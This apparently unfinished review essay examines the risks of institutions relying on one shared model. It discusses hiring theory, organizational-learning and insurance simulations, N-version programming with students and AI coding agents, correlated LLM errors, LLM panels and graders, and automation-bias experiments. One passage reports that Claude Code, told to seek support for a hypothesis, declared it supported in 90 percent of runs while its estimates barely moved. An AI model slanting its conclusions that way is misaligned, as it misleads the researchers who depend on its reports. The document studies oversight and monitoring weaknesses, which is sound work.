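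The proof compares the people hired under the best arrangement with those the firms actually hire. If earlier firms have taken people who make up at least half of the best arrangement's value, the actual hires are worth at least that much. Otherwise, people worth more than half of that value are still available when their firms' turns come. Each firm could get someone at least as good, on average, by switching to the source it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be doing at least that well. Without the assumption about ordering pairs, there is no limit to the harm that badly biased advice can do.

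### From rival firms to units of one institution

The result also applies to an institution whose units pick from a common list, cannot pick the same item, and contribute to one total, such as research teams choosing which chemical compounds to test. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example, a committee that wants to hire two people. After hiring its top choice, the committee can take the runner-up or meet again the next day and re-rank the remaining candidates. Under their conditions, a new, independent ranking is better, even if it is no more accurate than the old one.

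An institution has an advantage over rival firms because it can require the mixed arrangement that they have no reason to choose, but working out the best mix is harder. Kleinberg and Raghavan computed each firm's best choice when five firms, in a known order, hire from six candidates. If the algorithm is more accurate than the evaluator, the first firm should always use it. For the other four firms, each of the 16 possible combinations of algorithm and evaluator was best at some levels of accuracy.

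An institution can also do worse than a market. The guarantee that Kleinberg and colleagues prove depends on firms being free to use another source when it would serve them better, so it does not apply if head office requires every unit to use one model.

The result does not apply when people check the same proposal. At the heat pump company, the analyst's approval did not limit what the reviewer could approve, so no one had to settle for a second choice. Sharing the model did harm there because it removed a check. The result also does not apply when units can pick the same thing, as when two departments buy the same software.

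### A defence of monoculture

Raghavan also wrote, with Hedden, the fullest defence of monoculture. They consider the main objections and reject those about exclusion and about people's control over their own prospects.

The best-known objection to a shared algorithm is that someone rejected by one firm will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that once one firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up becomes the top candidate at the next. A subtler objection is that a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole group. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs. A shared algorithm shuts out a group only if it ranks every member in the bottom ten, and it seems much less likely that 90 separate algorithms would all do so. But with separate algorithms, people can miss out without being near the bottom of any list. If each firm has a different favourite, a person whom all the firms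 rank second may never get an offer.

Whether sharing one algorithm or using separate ones is riskier for groups depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group gets no jobs. If none does, sharing one prevents that outcome, while separate algorithms could still produce it by accident.

Using different models also does not guarantee that different people miss out each year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The first hires A and the second hires C. If both rankings reverse the next year, B misses out again.

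Some people worry that a single algorithm gives candidates too little control, because they can't improve their prospects, and others that it gives them too much, because one system is easy to game. Hedden and Raghavan answer the first worry by saying that a sensible algorithm will respond to things candidates can change, such as education. They respond to the second by noting that with many algorithms, a candidate can still choose one firm and game its system.

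These replies, like the point about a fixed number of jobs, are mostly convincing for hiring but have little bearing on an institution's own mistakes.

### The two objections they accept

Hedden and Raghavan accept that relying on one ordinary algorithm loses information that several could supply. Their main evidence, besides the 2021 result, is a model by Peng and Garg in which many firms use equally accurate algorithms with independent errors. A candidate gets a job if at least one firm's score is high enough. As the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1 if extreme errors are rare. If extreme errors are common, hiring becomes no better than a lottery, because the highest scores go to the candidates with the largest errors in their favor.

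They doubt the advantage is this large in practice. Real evaluators and algorithms make many of the same mistakes, and firms that can gain from private information will look for it.

The objection they find perhaps most compelling concerns exploration, which means trying uncertain options to learn about them. Suppose people in an institution repeatedly choose between two suppliers and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better supplier has an unlucky start, people stop using it and its record never recovers. With one shared record, the whole institution can get stuck with the worse supplier. If several groups keep separate records, some will probably settle on each supplier, and anyone who later combines the records can see which is better.

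Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single shared record is more likely than several separate ones to hide the better option. With separate records, the better option stays hidden only if every group gets stuck on the worse one. If each of three groups independently has a 20 percent chance of getting stuck, the chance that all three do is 0.8 percent.

But the groups in their model all start from the same early results, which reduces the benefit. If those results are misleading half the time, and w is 40 percent when they are and zero when they are not, a single group still gets stuck 20 percent of the time, but three groups all get stuck 3.2 percent of the time, four times as often as in the first case.

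Hiring forces some exploration, since firms cannot all employ the same person. Hedden and Raghavan therefore simulated firms hiring from 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Firms with separate sources of information still made better hires and produced a more useful record than firms sharing one source of the same quality.

They also mention several things that weaken the objection. Large online platforms deliberately show some results that they expect to be worse, to learn from the response. A few people who ignore the recommendations may be enough to keep the others informed. An algorithm can also deliberately favour uncertain options, though individual users may not want to take a risk for the benefit of later users. This reluctance is less of a problem inside an institution, which can pay for trials and spread the cost.

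In the supplier example, separate records help only if someone eventually compares them. Until then, the groups that settled on the worse supplier keep using it.

### Can one ensemble replace many models?

Hedden and Raghavan's main reply to both objections is that a single system can contain many models. An institution could average their outputs in an ensemble and give everyone the result. They tested this by simulating firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. The standard deviation of the error in each firm's estimates was half that of the candidates' true quality. Firms hired the best candidates when they used the ensemble, slightly worse ones with separate models, and somewhat worse ones still with one shared model of ordinary accuracy. The ensemble used all the estimates in each decision, rather than only one as with separate models.

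The ensemble also did well in the 200-round hiring simulation. It lost much less value than separate sources did, and its final record was about as good as theirs for identifying the best candidates.

This reply succeeds in principle, and it shows that the number of independent sources behind a decision matters more than the number of systems people use.

Hedden and Raghavan themselves raise the practical problem that someone has to build all the models first. One firm might give candidates a personality test while another looks at their social media, and a central designer may not think either is worth adding. To build an ensemble of hiring managers, the designer would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. The problem is less serious for an institution that can buy several existing forecasts.

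The models in an ensemble may also all fail on the same cases. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Reingold study how often this happens when several models are trained on the same data. Some of the error comes from chance in training, such as a random starting point, and retraining can help with that. But if the data contain no examples of some kind of case, every model may fail on it, however many times the training is repeated.

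Suppose 1 percent of good loan applicants belong to an unusual group, and a bank trains its models on 100 past applicants. The chance that none of the 100 comes from the group is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If none does, all the models may reject the group's members. With 500 applicants, the chance falls to about 0.7 percent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* proves that in the worst case only more data solves this problem. An ensemble of ten models trained on the same 100 applicants could therefore look diverse and still reject the same people.

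An average also hides disagreement. If one model in the ensemble forecasts sales of 60,000 heat pumps and four forecast 100,000, users who see only the average of 92,000 will not know that one model forecast a collapse. Showing them the separate forecasts would easily solve this. It is harder to keep the models different once everyone has started to learn from the combined result.

### March's simulation of organizational learning

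March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) simulates an organization with an official set of beliefs, which he calls the organizational code. Members learn from the code, and the code changes in response to their beliefs. An institution's shared world model can play the same role if people absorb its assumptions while specialists update it with what they know.

Reality in the simulation consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members starts with a random belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about every fact. On average they are right about a third of the facts, wrong about a third and undecided about the rest. The code starts at 0 on every fact.

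In every period, two things happen:

- Wherever a member disagrees with an opinion in the code, the member adopts the code's view with probability p₁. A high p₁ means that people conform quickly.
- The code looks to the members who are right about more facts than it is. Where most of them disagree with the code, it may change to their view. The probability depends on p₂, the code's speed of learning, and on the size of the majority. If p₂ is 0.5 and the members who disagree with the code outnumber the others by three, the code changes with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent.

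No one in the simulation observes reality directly. Members can improve their beliefs only by copying the organization's code, and the code can improve only by copying the better-informed members, including their false beliefs. Eventually every member agrees with the code about everything, and learning stops. March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and measured how many facts the organization had right when learning stopped.

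Organizations whose members conformed slowly ended up knowing more. The best results by far came when members conformed slowly and the code learned quickly. When members conformed quickly, the organization did better if the code learned slowly.

Conformity helps each member immediately but harms the organization later. The code is usually closer to the truth than the average member, so copying it usually helps. But the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. If the code stays the same, only 1 percent of members' conflicting beliefs survive two periods when p₁ is 0.9, compared with 81 percent when p₁ is 0.1. With fast conformity, a member who is right about something the code has wrong will probably give up the correct belief before the code can learn it.

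This is a serious problem for the ensemble reply. An ensemble uses existing independent knowledge well, but the institution may stop producing more of it if everyone adopts the ensemble's conclusions immediately. At the heat pump company, a salesperson who had heard about the new heating networks might have accepted the official forecast before anyone could add that knowledge to the model.

March's result is less useful as practical advice about how slowly people should learn. He measured what everyone knew at the end of the process, and slow learners take longer to reach that point. A company that has to order parts this quarter cannot wait for the best eventual forecast. The simulation also updates the organization's code only from members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code, which assumes that the organization can identify those members. If it followed the most confident people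 instead, slow learning might only preserve a wider variety of mistakes.

### An insurance market with one to four risk models

The firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model lose a little under ordinary conditions, but insurers also have to survive catastrophes. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) models a whole market of insurers covering 20,000 properties in four regions, each of which has a catastrophe about once every 33 years. Firms collect premiums, hold capital, pay dividends and go bankrupt if they cannot pay claims. They can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

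Each firm uses one risk model to decide how much business it can safely accept. Each model underestimates the risk in one region and overestimates it in the other three. In the first setting, all firms use the same model, so all are overexposed in the same region. In the others, the firms divide equally among two, three or four models, each of which underestimates the risk in a different region. The models are equally good overall, so any difference in results comes only from the number of models in use.

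Heinrich and colleagues ran each setting 400 times, using the same 400 sequences of catastrophes for every setting. Each run lasted 4,000 simulated months, and they discarded the first 1,200 to give the market time to settle. The table gives the number of cascades in which more than 10 percent of all firms failed. The safety margin is a firm's capital divided by the loss that only one catastrophe in 200 would exceed, according to the firm's risk model.

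| Risk models in use | Reinsurance, safety margin 2 | No reinsurance, safety margin 2 | Reinsurance, safety margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 |

With reinsurance and the higher safety margin, using two models instead of one reduced the number of large cascades by 28 percent, and using four reduced it by 63 percent. The total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed, so sharing a model mainly affected how many firms failed together. More than a third of the market failed in the worst cascades with one model, while cascades above 27 percent were rare with four.

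Customers were also better off with more models. The average number of insurers rose from about 52 with one model to 68 with four, and fewer properties went uninsured. In a 2021 summary of the journal version, Heinrich, Farmer and Sabuco report around 20 percent more surviving firms, half as many uninsured risks and 50 percent more available capital. The effect on unpaid claims was less clear, partly because insurers sold less cover when they all used one model, which left fewer claims that could go unpaid.

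According to the 2019 paper's abstract, using too few models also lowers profits across the industry. The paper's results compare failures, capital, premiums and the number of firms in each setting but do not include profits, so the size of that effect is unclear.

Reinsurance slightly reduced the number of large cascades when all firms used one model, but increased it by 17 to 27 percent when two or more models were in use. Reinsurance spreads an insurer's losses, but it also links firms, so a reinsurer that fails can bring down its clients. Reinsurance still helped customers, since more properties generally went uninsured without it.

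The table also shows that extra capital can prevent more large cascades than a variety of models can. A market with one model and a safety margin of 2 had 4,212 large cascades, compared with 10,323 in a market with four models and a margin of 1. An institution that cannot find a good second model could therefore still protect itself by holding a larger safety margin of capital, although idle capital is expensive.

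The simulation's design favors using several models, because each of its four models is built with a weak spot in a different place. If they all underestimated risk in the same region, the market would behave much as it did with one model. Models that vendors fit to the same storm records may well be closer to that case.

### What simulations cannot establish

Simulations cannot show how often their assumptions hold in practice. Heinrich and colleagues built different faults into their risk models, and Hedden and Raghavan assumed that firms make independent errors. Their results show how much variety among models helps when it exists, but not how much real models vary.

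The numbers are also poor estimates of real frequencies. Heinrich and colleagues describe their market as "an entirely hypothetical world" and did not fit it to data from real insurers. The 63 percent fall in large cascades is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Results can also depend on how the modeller defines success. March measured knowledge at the end of the simulation, but measuring it after a few periods could favour faster conformity. Kleinberg and Raghavan added up the value of all hires, which does not show who went without a job.

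None of these simulations includes someone whose job is to check another person's decision, and for institutions this is the biggest gap. The simulated firms choose, learn or go bankrupt, but no reviewer asks an analyst to explain a forecast, and no board rejects a plan. Finding out whether a shared model makes real reviewers less likely to notice an error requires experiments on people.

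## Tests of whether separate models make the same errors

The simulated insurers' risk models were designed to have different weak spots, but an institution that buys a second forecasting model, or uses another AI system to check the first one's work, has no guarantee that the two will differ in this way. The most direct way to test whether two models fail on different cases is to give them the same cases, with known answers, and count how often both get a case wrong.

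### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of this kind comes from safety-critical software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few mediocre programs can make one very reliable system. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), when engineers were already using pairs of separately written programs on Airbus aircraft and Swedish railways.

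Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and produce 241 yes-or-no results for each case. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and counted any difference from the results of a heavily tested reference program as a failure.

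Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got 99 percent of cases right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about 127 cases of shared failure, according to a recalculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Some came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the other did. Differences in the programmers' backgrounds did little to prevent shared faults. In the early analysis, every shared fault turned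 up at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

Voting still helped a lot. Knight and Leveson's failure counts imply that the average program failed on about 702 cases in a million, while the average majority of three failed on about 37. If failures had been independent, the majority would have failed on about one case in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to use three programs, but would have underestimated the majority's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

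Knight and Leveson suggested that testing might catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions, leaving a disproportionate number of shared faults. The review at the heat pump company had the same effect.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the method's inventors, and several of his former students attacked the result for years. They said the student programmers had worked casually, with too little testing and on too small a problem, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

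In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (about 1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in every UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Counting identical faults also doesn't show how often programs fail together, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same case. The UCLA team had not tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms, so the six programs started from nearly the same design.

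The reply is persuasive, and the UCLA figures lend some support to the idea that testing leaves shared faults behind. The UCLA team found another identical pair among the 11 faults discovered after acceptance, although these numbers are tiny. A NASA-led study provides better evidence. It ran 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 cases. The programs' failures were not independent either, and one of the critics, John Kelly, worked on the study.

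That result shows that separately written programs can't be assumed to fail independently. No one had compared processes on the same problem, so it's unclear how much a better process would reduce the overlap in failures. Experiments may never answer that question for the most dangerous systems. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible test can establish independence at extreme levels of reliability. US aviation regulators, for example, want critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours.

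### AI agents write the same program

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used five coding agents and 23 underlying models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for versions of the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. The table compares the two experiments, each of which used a million test cases. The average for student votes comes from the published failure counts.

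| | Students (1986) | AI agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Such cases expected from independent failures | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |

The AI agents wrote better programs than the students on average, and their joint failures exceeded the level expected if failures were independent by a smaller margin. But voting cut the agents' failures by a factor of only three, compared with 19 for the students.

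Most of the agents' joint failures came from a single mistake. Two of the launch conditions involve the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. As a result, 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same cases, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs came from different coding agents. Groups of three programs deciding by majority vote tended either never to fail or to fail on about 416 cases, nearly all of them presumably due to this mistake.

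Much of the average gain also came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for a majority of three.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider the results strong evidence for using several programs, since 68 percent of the possible trios never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. That is a real gain at low cost. But none of the 11 accepted programs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, failed, so any one of them would have done better than the average trio. A buyer would have needed something like the million test cases to know that in advance.

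### Wrong answers that language models share

A program either matches the reference or fails, but two models can give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question. Their disagreement at least lets a reviewer see that there is a problem.

The 60 percent agreement figure that the Gradient Institute cites comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares models' answers on two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard questions. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would produce agreement a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten options per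 question, the average was 42 percent, against 12.7 percent by chance.

These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong. They don't show how often both models were wrong, so a formula for the effective number of judges can't use them directly.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. On HELM, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed with others about 5 points more often when both were wrong, and agreement rose further if both models were accurate. An institution that replaces two models with more accurate ones will see fewer errors, but when both new models are wrong, they may be more likely to give the same wrong answer.

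Models sold under different brand names may also be the same model. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

The study also tested using one model to grade another. A grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grader. They underestimated stronger models because they could not recognize correct answers to questions they had got wrong. A company that uses one AI system to audit another could therefore underestimate the second system's error rate. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of grader and model against known answers.

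The models on these leaderboards, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, date mostly from 2024 or earlier.

### Panels of AI reviewers

In a test closer to an approval process, Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject proposals in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing computer code, and telling true answers from popular misconceptions. In the mathematics task, half of the solutions contained a planted arithmetic error. Twenty of the models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and many of those were small or old. The other eight included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were recent at the time, though newer models have since overtaken them. Each model judged each of the 1,557 proposals four times, once with randomness turned off and three times with it on, giving 174,384 votes in total.

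Asking the same model again was almost useless. The hidden scores behind its repeated votes had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes reduced losses by only 0.001. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, so a second model did add information. The middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from roughly 0.24 to 0.85, so the choice of second model could matter a great deal.

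Li and Hai found that model family was a poor guide to whether two models would make the same errors. Pairs from the same family had a lower correlation on bad proposals than pairs from different families (0.48 compared with 0.60), but the difference could be due to chance after adjusting for the models' ability and the task. This conflicts somewhat with Kim and colleagues' finding about developers. The safest approach is for an institution to measure how much the errors of the particular models overlap on its own cases.

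Increasing the panel from three models to 25 brought modest gains, reducing the majority's loss by about a fifth in checking claims and by 11 to 13 percent in reviewing code and spotting misconceptions. In mathematics, where many small models performed close to chance, the larger panel did slightly worse.

Asking how many votes to require turned out to be more useful. Li and Hai defined loss as the share of good proposals rejected plus the share of bad ones accepted, and they gave the second share between a quarter and four times the weight of the first. They chose each panel's vote threshold using half of the cases and measured the results on the other half.

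| How the panel chose its threshold | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest expected loss, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Lowest expected loss, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

About 82 percent of the improvement came from taking into account how bad each kind of mistake is, and 18 percent came from modelling the correlations. So an institution with too little data to estimate correlations can get most of the benefit by deciding which mistake is worse and setting the threshold accordingly. Modelling the correlations helps the institution use the panel members' votes better, but doesn't make the members more independent.

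The correlations are rough estimates. Li and Hai could not estimate them for models that approved or rejected nearly everything, and they had to adjust about three quarters of the correlation matrices before using them.

### Forecasters who share an outcome

The first study in Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* also found that the errors of supposedly separate AI systems were highly correlated. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with noise.

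The number is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Both models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, which alone makes the errors correlated.

Suppose two people ignore the questions and each type a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If half of the questions resolve yes, the outcome has a variance of 0.25, and each person's forecasts have a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The only thing their errors have in common is the outcome, so the correlation between them is

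0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

That is almost the figure Spiro found, even though the two people share no reasoning. At the other extreme, two forecasters who knew the true probability of every event would have an error correlation of 1.

The 0.77 correlation is still a fair guide to how little an institution gains by averaging the three models, because averaging cannot remove the uncertainty in the outcome itself. But it is poor evidence that the models produce their forecasts in similar ways. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. That comparison is meaningful only if those studies defined error the same way and asked similar questions.

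A simple remedy is to calculate the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no. The outcome is then constant within each group, so it can't create a correlation. Li and Hai's method does this by treating good and bad proposals separately.

Spiro's other results do suggest some avoidable error. The Metaculus crowd's average squared error was about half that of the best model, and all three models, which date from 2024, overestimated the chance of yes by 7 to 14 percentage points. This shared bias may simply reflect hedging, since anyone who hedges towards 50 percent will overestimate yes if most questions resolve no.

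### Similar models or hard questions?

Even with the outcome held constant, two models will tend to fail together if some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model gets 95 percent of the easy half of the questions right and 50 percent of the hard half, and the models err independently within each half. Each model is then wrong on 27.5 percent of all questions. If their errors were independent across the whole set, both would be wrong on 0.275², or 7.6 percent, of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 12.6 percent, because their errors cluster on the hard questions.

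*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines how much this matters for earlier results, including those from Kim and colleagues' study, which Garg co-wrote. Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. The method treats every answer option separately, so it can also allow for a wrong answer that nearly all models tend to choose. Most of the excess agreement shrank substantially, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

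That could mean the models are not unusually alike, but the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method will classify the questions in it as hard and detect no excess agreement. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost uncorrelated, and the correlation emerged only as other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Their data cannot show which interpretation of the HELM results is right.

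The choice of baseline makes little difference to how far an institution should trust two matching answers. If both models fail on 12.6 percent of cases, the two checks will fail together that often, whatever the reason. But the reason affects the remedy. If the models share a blind spot from similar training, a person or a differently built model may catch the error. If the question is hard for everyone because the evidence is missing or misleading, the institution needs new evidence rather than another judge. Testing people and models on the same cases would help distinguish these causes.

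### Where models do differ

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (NeurIPS 2025), Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. They found that the models were clearly similar but rarely all rejected the same person. Rewording the prompt for a single model also produced some variety, unlike the simple repetition in Li and Hai's test.

Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation was less encouraging. When 20 firms each chose a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. Random rankings would have left out only 0.3 percent. The strict cut-off may explain part of the difference from Gorecki and Hardt's result. Random rankings are also a harsh baseline, since sensible employers would all turn down an applicant who lacked the necessary skills.

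Letting models reason before they answer may make their answers less alike. In an additional test, Li and Hai found that step-by-step reasoning lowered the correlation between open-weight models on bad proposals by 0.19 in checking claims and 0.11 in spotting misconceptions. For the eight leading models, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance. Their correlations started higher, at 0.90 and 0.78, although these averages come from only three and ten pairs of models. In a test of five models, reasoning also lowered the correlation between repeated votes by the same model from 1.00 to 0.80, making repeated votes somewhat useful.

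Open-ended work allows more varied answers than a yes-or-no vote. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did the whole analysis 20 times with no memory of earlier runs.

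The agents used a range of methods across runs. Codex's methods varied about as much as the human teams' did, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models per run as Codex. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams', and all three groups most often found no clear effect. But on a combined measure of support for social policy, both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' in the same direction, possibly because both agents built the measure more uniformly. The study measures variety rather than error because the question has no agreed answer.

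When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates barely changed, but the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent. The runs still used varied methods, so a manager who checked only whether the methods differed would have seen 20 apparently separate analyses, nearly all reaching the conclusion the researchers had asked for.

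## Experiments on people who work from the same model

An error in a shared model does little harm if the people who use the model notice it. Experiments can measure how often people notice, because the researchers decide when the model will be wrong and can see how each person responds.

### Automation bias in a flight simulator

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking other information. It leads people to follow the system's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

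In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes the classic experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six.

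| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events and followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. Students without the aid missed 3 percent of the unannounced events.

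The aid still reduced the average number of errors from about 16 to 11. But more than half of the remaining errors occurred on the 12 events where the aid failed. If an institution relied on such an aid, its members would make fewer mistakes but tend to make them on the same events.

The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought it announced 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent. Aviation Today also describes a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. The pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough evidence.

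### Reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. A third of the participants worked without AI. The rest could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer, with an explanation, to others.

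People without AI answered 45.8 percent of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to it answered 71.0 percent correctly when its advice was right and 31.5 percent when its advice was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them wrong advice, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time. Access to AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of the AI's advice was wrong.

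Even this unreliable assistant helped on average, since the two results with AI average about 51 percent. Assuming people always followed it as readily as they did here, it would improve their accuracy if it was right on more than about 36 percent of the puzzles.

The same figures give a rough idea of how far a shared assistant would correlate people's errors. Shaw and Nave varied the advice separately for each person, so the participants did not all receive the same mistakes. Suppose instead that everyone gets the same advice on each puzzle, that it is wrong half the time, and that people otherwise err independently. Each person then has a 29 percent chance of error on half of the puzzles and a 68.5 percent chance on the other half. The correlation between two people's observed errors is

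[(0.685 − 0.29)/2]² / (0.4875 × 0.5125) = 0.16

At that correlation, even an unlimited group is equivalent to only about six independent people. If the assistant were wrong only one time in ten, the correlation would fall to about 0.06, but more than two thirds of the group would still be wrong on the puzzles the assistant got wrong. So a low average correlation can be misleading if an institution's model seldom fails.

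### Doctors who see a wrong suggestion

Professional skill helps people resist wrong suggestions, but not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product and made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers.

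Adding more readers would not solve this problem. Suppose three very experienced radiologists see the same suggestion, judge the mammogram separately and go with the majority. If their remaining errors are independent, the majority will be right 92 percent of the time when the suggestion is right, but only 43 percent of the time when it is wrong, which is slightly worse than one of them would do alone.

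A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the AI. Since every physician had access to the AI, the trial did not test whether they would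 have done better without it.

Doctors may rely on AI less at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the groups. This is evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale. But the comparison did not measure how they responded to known errors, so it does not show whether they would catch a bad assessment.

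### Feedback, pay and explanations

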